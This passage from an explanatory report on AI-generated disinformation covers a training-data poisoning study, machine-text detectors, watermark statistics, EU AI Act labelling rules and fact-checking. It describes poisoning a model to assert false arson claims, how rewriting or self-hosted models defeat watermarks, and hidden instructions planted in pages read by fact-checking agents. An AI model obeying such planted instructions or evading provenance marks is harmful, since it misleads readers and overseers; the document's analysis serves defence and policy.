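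Reliable articles could fill the gap. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to cover such topics in advance and display warnings where good sources are missing. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But someone has to notice each false claim and write the article, and a propagandist with a language model can invent claims faster than people can do this.

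False documents can also enter the training data, where no defence in the retriever will catch them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts that blamed Australia's 2019–20 bushfires on more than 180 arrested arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It often did so without giving the false number, so testing it only on how many people police had arrested could have missed the arson story.

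## Detecting, watermarking and labelling generated text

An editor who receives an article about Pellworth may want to know whether a machine wrote it, whether it is propaganda and whether its claim is false. A tool that tests for one of these properties doesn't establish the other two, because they occur in almost any combination.

| Text | Machine-written | Propaganda | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
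| The council has a model write an accurate notice about bridge repairs. | Yes | No | No |
| A retired teacher writes in her newsletter that the bridge opened in 1862. | No | No | Yes |
| Council staff write months of posters that praise only Pellworth's silversmiths. | No | Yes | No |
| The museum's owner runs a campaign of generated articles crediting the baker with the teaspoon. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

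A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag the council's notice because a model wrote it, and pass the teacher's newsletter because a person did. Propaganda detectors look for a style of argument that honest journalism often uses too. *Propaganda Forensics* cites results from Faye and colleagues, who classed 78% of the articles in a propaganda collection as opinion, but also 55% of mainstream articles. Neither kind of detector can recover what the user asked for, so neither can establish whether the user or the model came up with the false claim.

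### How detectors recognise machine-written text

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that learns from labelled examples which features distinguish human-written from machine-written text. It can be extremely accurate on text that resembles its examples, but according to *Propaganda Forensics*, such classifiers transfer poorly to other generators, subjects and languages. The detector that Pan and colleagues built in 2023 went from near-perfect to little better than guessing on some fakes when its training examples came from a different collection. A high score on English news from one model is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on Armenian news from a model released last month.

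Other detectors need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a reference model, often as perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if the reference model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because the software mostly picks tokens that its model gives a high probability, and models trained on similar text largely give high probabilities to the same tokens. But predictable human writing, such as legal notices and weather reports, can also have low perplexity, and the score depends on the reference model.

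Controlled generation makes detection harder because the detector doesn't have the prompt. In the teaspoon example, the generating model had the baker's story in its prompt and gave "Pellworth" a probability of 0.9. A reference model given only the article might assign the same word a probability of one in a million, which makes the text look less predictable, and so more human, than it was under the generating model. The effect fades after the first mention, since the reference model can then predict the name from the earlier text. It matters most in short texts with many invented names.

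A related group of methods makes many small changes to a text and measures how they affect its probability under a language model. Almost any change tends to make generated text less probable, while changes to human writing can raise or lower its probability. According to *Propaganda Forensics*, these methods work less well when someone has edited the text or when the generating model was trained on human feedback, as InstructGPT was and most chatbots are.

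Fairoze, Garg and Jha, computer scientists who designed a watermark that anyone can check, think that all detectors of this sort will make more errors as models improve. They argue that developers build models to produce realistic text, and the more realistic the text is, the less there is to detect. But developers train models to please raters as well as to imitate people, and training to please raters leaves habits of its own. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions two that commercial detectors can look for, frequent contrasts of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of the word "quietly". Such habits change with each model, so a detector that relies on them needs constant retraining.

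### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 articles, 100 of them generated by models. Its detector catches 95% of the generated articles and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 human-written ones. It flags 95 generated articles and 99 human-written ones, so 49% of the 194 flagged articles are generated.

If $\pi$ is the share of articles that are generated, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the rate of false alarms, the chance that a flagged article is really generated is

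$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as $\pi$ changes:

| Generated articles in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

A vendor can therefore quote one accuracy figure for a product whose flags are nearly always right on one website and wrong half the time on another. The figures also measure only whether a person or a model wrote an article. If ten of the 100 generated articles argue for a predetermined false claim, the 194 flagged articles will include nine or ten of them, about one in twenty, so a moderator who deleted everything flagged would mostly delete harmless writing.

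In 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had a watermark for text and was holding it back. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company considered the rate of false alarms low for a single text but worried about errors across large volumes. It was also concerned about unfair effects on non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

Detectors are more useful on a whole site than on a single article. If people wrote everything on a site, the detector in the example should flag about one article in 100. If it flags 60 in 100, chance is not a reasonable explanation, even though any one of those flags might be wrong. This inference assumes that the errors are unrelated. Human writers who all follow the same rigid template could trigger 60 false alarms for a single reason, so an investigator would also want other evidence, such as the leaked instructions that exposed CopyCop.

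### Putting a mark into the text

A developer can add a watermark to generated text rather than rely on accidental traces to detect it. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, invisible to readers but detectable with a secret key. Researchers proposed a simple version in 2023.

Before generating each token, the software feeds the preceding token and the key into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses the output to select a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as favoured tokens. It then raises the score of every favoured token by a fixed amount, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

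Suppose the model is equally likely to call the Pellworth bridge "small" or "modest", and only "modest" is on the watermark's list of favoured tokens. Raising its score by 2 multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the model now writes "modest" 88% of the time. After a different preceding word, "small" might be on the list instead. But if the prompt fixes the year the bridge opened, the model may give "1862" a probability of 0.999, and even if every other token were favoured, the watermark would lower that probability only to about 0.993. The watermark therefore affects the wording around the false claim and hardly ever the claim itself.

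To test an article, someone with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the favoured tokens. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. If the article has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are favoured, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top line is the number of favoured tokens beyond what an unmarked text would contain on average. The bottom line is the standard deviation of that number, the amount by which it typically varies through luck. With $T = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, an unmarked article should have about 50 favoured tokens, give or take 6.1. If this one has 90, then $z = 40/6.12$, or about 6.5. An unmarked article would reach 90 less than once in a billion tries, provided that its tokens behave like independent draws. (Repeated phrases break that assumption, because the same pair of words gives the same result every time.)

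The tester chooses how much evidence to require. With 200 tokens, a threshold of 65 favoured tokens gives about one false alarm in 100 unmarked articles, and a threshold of 80 gives a few in a million, but a stricter threshold also misses more marked articles. The main advantage over a trained classifier is that the tester can calculate the rate of false alarms in advance. A classifier's rate has to be measured on samples and may change with the next kind of text.

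A watermark is harder to detect in a short text, because $z$ grows with the square root of the length. In a 50-token text with the same 45% share of favoured tokens, $z$ is only 3.3. Rewriting also weakens a watermark, since it replaces words that carried the pattern with words that don't.

Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model could reasonably write either of two words, it normally chooses using a random number. With this method, it instead uses a number computed from a key and the preceding words, without raising either word's score. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves are as unpredictable to the players as they would be with dice, but someone who knows about the digits can later check whether the game followed them.

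Some critics' objection that any influence on word choice must make writing worse applies better to watermarks that raise the scores of certain words than to those that change the source of randomness. When Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, approval ratings showed no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a reply to the objection from Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of Europe's marking rules. She says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a length threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussions with major providers.

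### Which models mark their text

In November 2025, Google was watermarking Gemini's text with SynthID, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). The institute found no text watermark for Anthropic and reported that OpenAI had developed a method but was still researching alternatives. Google has built SynthID into Gemini's production systems and released code that lets others watermark text from models they run themselves (InfoQ, 2026).

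A year later, the other two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have followed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including some from before 2026, although six of the older models don't carry the mark reliably under all settings. The mark applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. OpenAI took a narrower approach, announcing on 5 October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union over the following weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Businesses that build on its models can turn the mark on anywhere, but it is off by default.

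In OpenAI's published tests of its watermarking method, textGrain, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less freedom in choosing words. News articles probably fall somewhere in between, because their names and figures are fixed but much of the other wording can vary. Only some of the articles that Vykopal and colleagues generated would be long enough to match the 400-token passages.

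For 400-token texts, OpenAI's detector matches the invented detector above, catching 95% of watermarked texts with a 1% false alarm rate. If it checked 10,000 articles, 100 of them watermarked, about half of its flags would also be wrong. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more watermarked texts. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of the risk of errors.

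A positive result also doesn't show that the ideas came from the model. Anthropic warns that people often have Claude proofread, translate or summarise someone else's writing, and the output can carry a mark. A translation is marked throughout because Claude chose every word, but a proofread essay may have too few changes for the mark to be detected. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because each company's key detects only that company's marks. An editor who wanted to rule out the leading models would have to ask several companies, and still couldn't rule out other models.

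A watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The software that picks the tokens adds the mark, and a person who runs an open-weight model controls that software. *Propaganda Forensics* therefore calls watermarking unsuitable for adversarial settings. If CopyCop did host its own Llama models, no change to ChatGPT or Claude would have watermarked its articles.

Watermarking is better suited to campaigns that use hosted models, but detection still depends on whether the provider marks its text and how much of the wording the model chose. Operators of the Iranian campaign Bogus Bylines had ChatGPT polish long articles under seven invented names. If the operators supplied most of the wording, a watermark would have been hard to detect, and OpenAI still doesn't mark text by default for users outside the European Union. A watermark would have been easier to detect in DC Weekly's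 rewrites, because a model chose most of the words.

### What European law requires

This marking is largely a response to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives separate duties to providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, which allows for the weaknesses of text watermarks.

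Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when a model has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, the duty to disclose text doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The extension covers only the providers' duty to mark their output, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Both dates have now passed, so older systems must comply too.

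The law doesn't prescribe a particular watermark. On 10 June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a code, drafted by independent experts, that gives companies practical steps. Signing is voluntary. Because the Commission has judged the code adequate, signatories can use its measures to show that they comply with the law, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

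By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU, but nobody can assume they follow the code.

A provider's mark doesn't fulfil the publisher's duty to tell the audience. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the Commission has explicitly said an invisible mark isn't enough to do this for deepfakes. The firm advises companies that rely on human review to be able to show that it took place.

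The exception for reviewed text makes sense for ordinary newspapers. If the editor of the Pellworth paper checks a generated report on the bridge's safety and answers for its errors, readers have much the same protection as with a reporter's article. An article about who invented the teaspoon might not need a label even without review, because the subject is hardly a matter of public interest. CopyCop's sites would have a weak claim to the exception, because they published a model's notes to its user, which suggests that nobody had reviewed the articles.

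The Bogus Bylines articles are again a difficult case, because they appeared in real publications and editors at some of these accepted them. If an editor reviewed such an article in good faith and the publication took responsibility for it, the exception would probably apply, and readers would see no label on text written with ChatGPT and published under an invented journalist's name.

### Labels, and people who won't use them

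The Commission argues that labels help people recognise generated content and so reduce the risk of deception. According to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites findings that engagement with media drops significantly once people know it is AI-generated. Ashley Casovan, who works on AI governance at a privacy association, thinks people underestimate the difference between guessing whether something is AI-generated and seeing a verified symbol.

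Another advantage of a labelling duty is that an authority can enforce it without judging whether a claim is true, which it may not want to do. An authority acting against disinformation generally has to show that the claim is false and that someone meant to deceive, whereas for a missing label it has to show only that a model generated the text and that no exception applies. The Pellworth museum could therefore be in breach over its campaign without anyone settling who invented the teaspoon, if the subject were important enough for the law to cover.

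One objection to labelling is that covert operators won't do it. An operation that invents its journalists has no reason to disclose its use of AI, and if it works from Russia or Iran, European regulators have little power over it. The signatories of the code's section for deployers include several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and many marketing agencies, all of which were unlikely to run covert propaganda in the first place.

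If readers get used to seeing labels on generated text, they may take an unlabelled article for human work and trust it more, which would help people who ignore the labelling rule. Labels also disadvantage honest users, because they don't distinguish accurate articles from false ones. In the experiment on universal basic income described earlier, participants thought an ordinary news article was less accurate when it was labelled.

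The providers' marks partly answer the objection, since they don't depend on the publisher's honesty. A covert operator who uses a marked model publishes the mark with the text, and Anthropic already offers its detector to eligible media organisations and fact-checkers. An editor could test an unsolicited article from an unknown contributor. A positive result would be a reason to call the contributor but hardly to reject the article, because many real writers use a model to improve their English. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) similarly concludes that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies.

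### Checking the claim instead

Fact-checkers test whether an article's claim is true, regardless of who wrote it. This works equally well on the retired teacher's newsletter and the museum's generated campaign, and rewording a false claim doesn't help it pass. One check can also cover many articles. DC Weekly published more than a dozen false stories among thousands of other articles. Fact-checkers could have gone straight to the false stories, whereas a detector of machine-written text would have flagged thousands of rewritten news reports, most of them roughly accurate, and might have missed the false stories if people had written them.

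Fact-checkers would have found much less to disprove in the slanted rewrites. CopyCop's article about bicycle thefts described real thefts and blamed the government for them, which is a judgement about causes. A fact-checker can call that judgement unsupported, but explaining why takes longer than explaining that a date is wrong.

A model with access to a search engine can pick out a checkable statement, search for evidence, compare the two and write a verdict with an explanation. Wei and colleagues also describe systems that examine images, and agents that browse the web and use other tools over many steps.

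The 2026 audits described earlier suggest that chatbots often debunk false narratives when reliable outlets have covered the subject, and do worse when they haven't. The chatbots in the NPR test debunked about three quarters of the narratives, but people had already fact-checked all of the narratives, so the chatbots may have relied partly on that work. This makes chatbots a good way to bring existing fact-checks to more people, but the test is weaker evidence that they could replace fact-checkers.

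A model that checks facts by searching is a question-answering system, so corpus pollution can mislead it too. Wei and colleagues list further weaknesses. An attacker can fabricate evidence for a claim, make false documents rank higher in search results, or hide instructions to the model in a page it will read. In a system with many steps, an early mistake can carry through to the verdict. The same researchers found much less work on these weaknesses than on how people misuse models to carry out attacks, although work on the weaknesses has recently begun to grow.

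Human fact-checkers can telephone the Pellworth archive, which is sometimes the only way to find out when a bridge opened. But they are slow, so readers of a false article seldom get the immediate rebuttal that worked in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Wei and colleagues recommend systems in which models search, people decide, and a record of the evidence lets others check both the search and the decision. They also want researchers to judge these systems by how much they reduce risk within a limited budget, rather than by accuracy on a fixed set of examples. A newsroom with two fact-checkers has to choose which of the day's claims to check first, and a claim that is spreading fast deserves attention whether or not a machine wrote the article.
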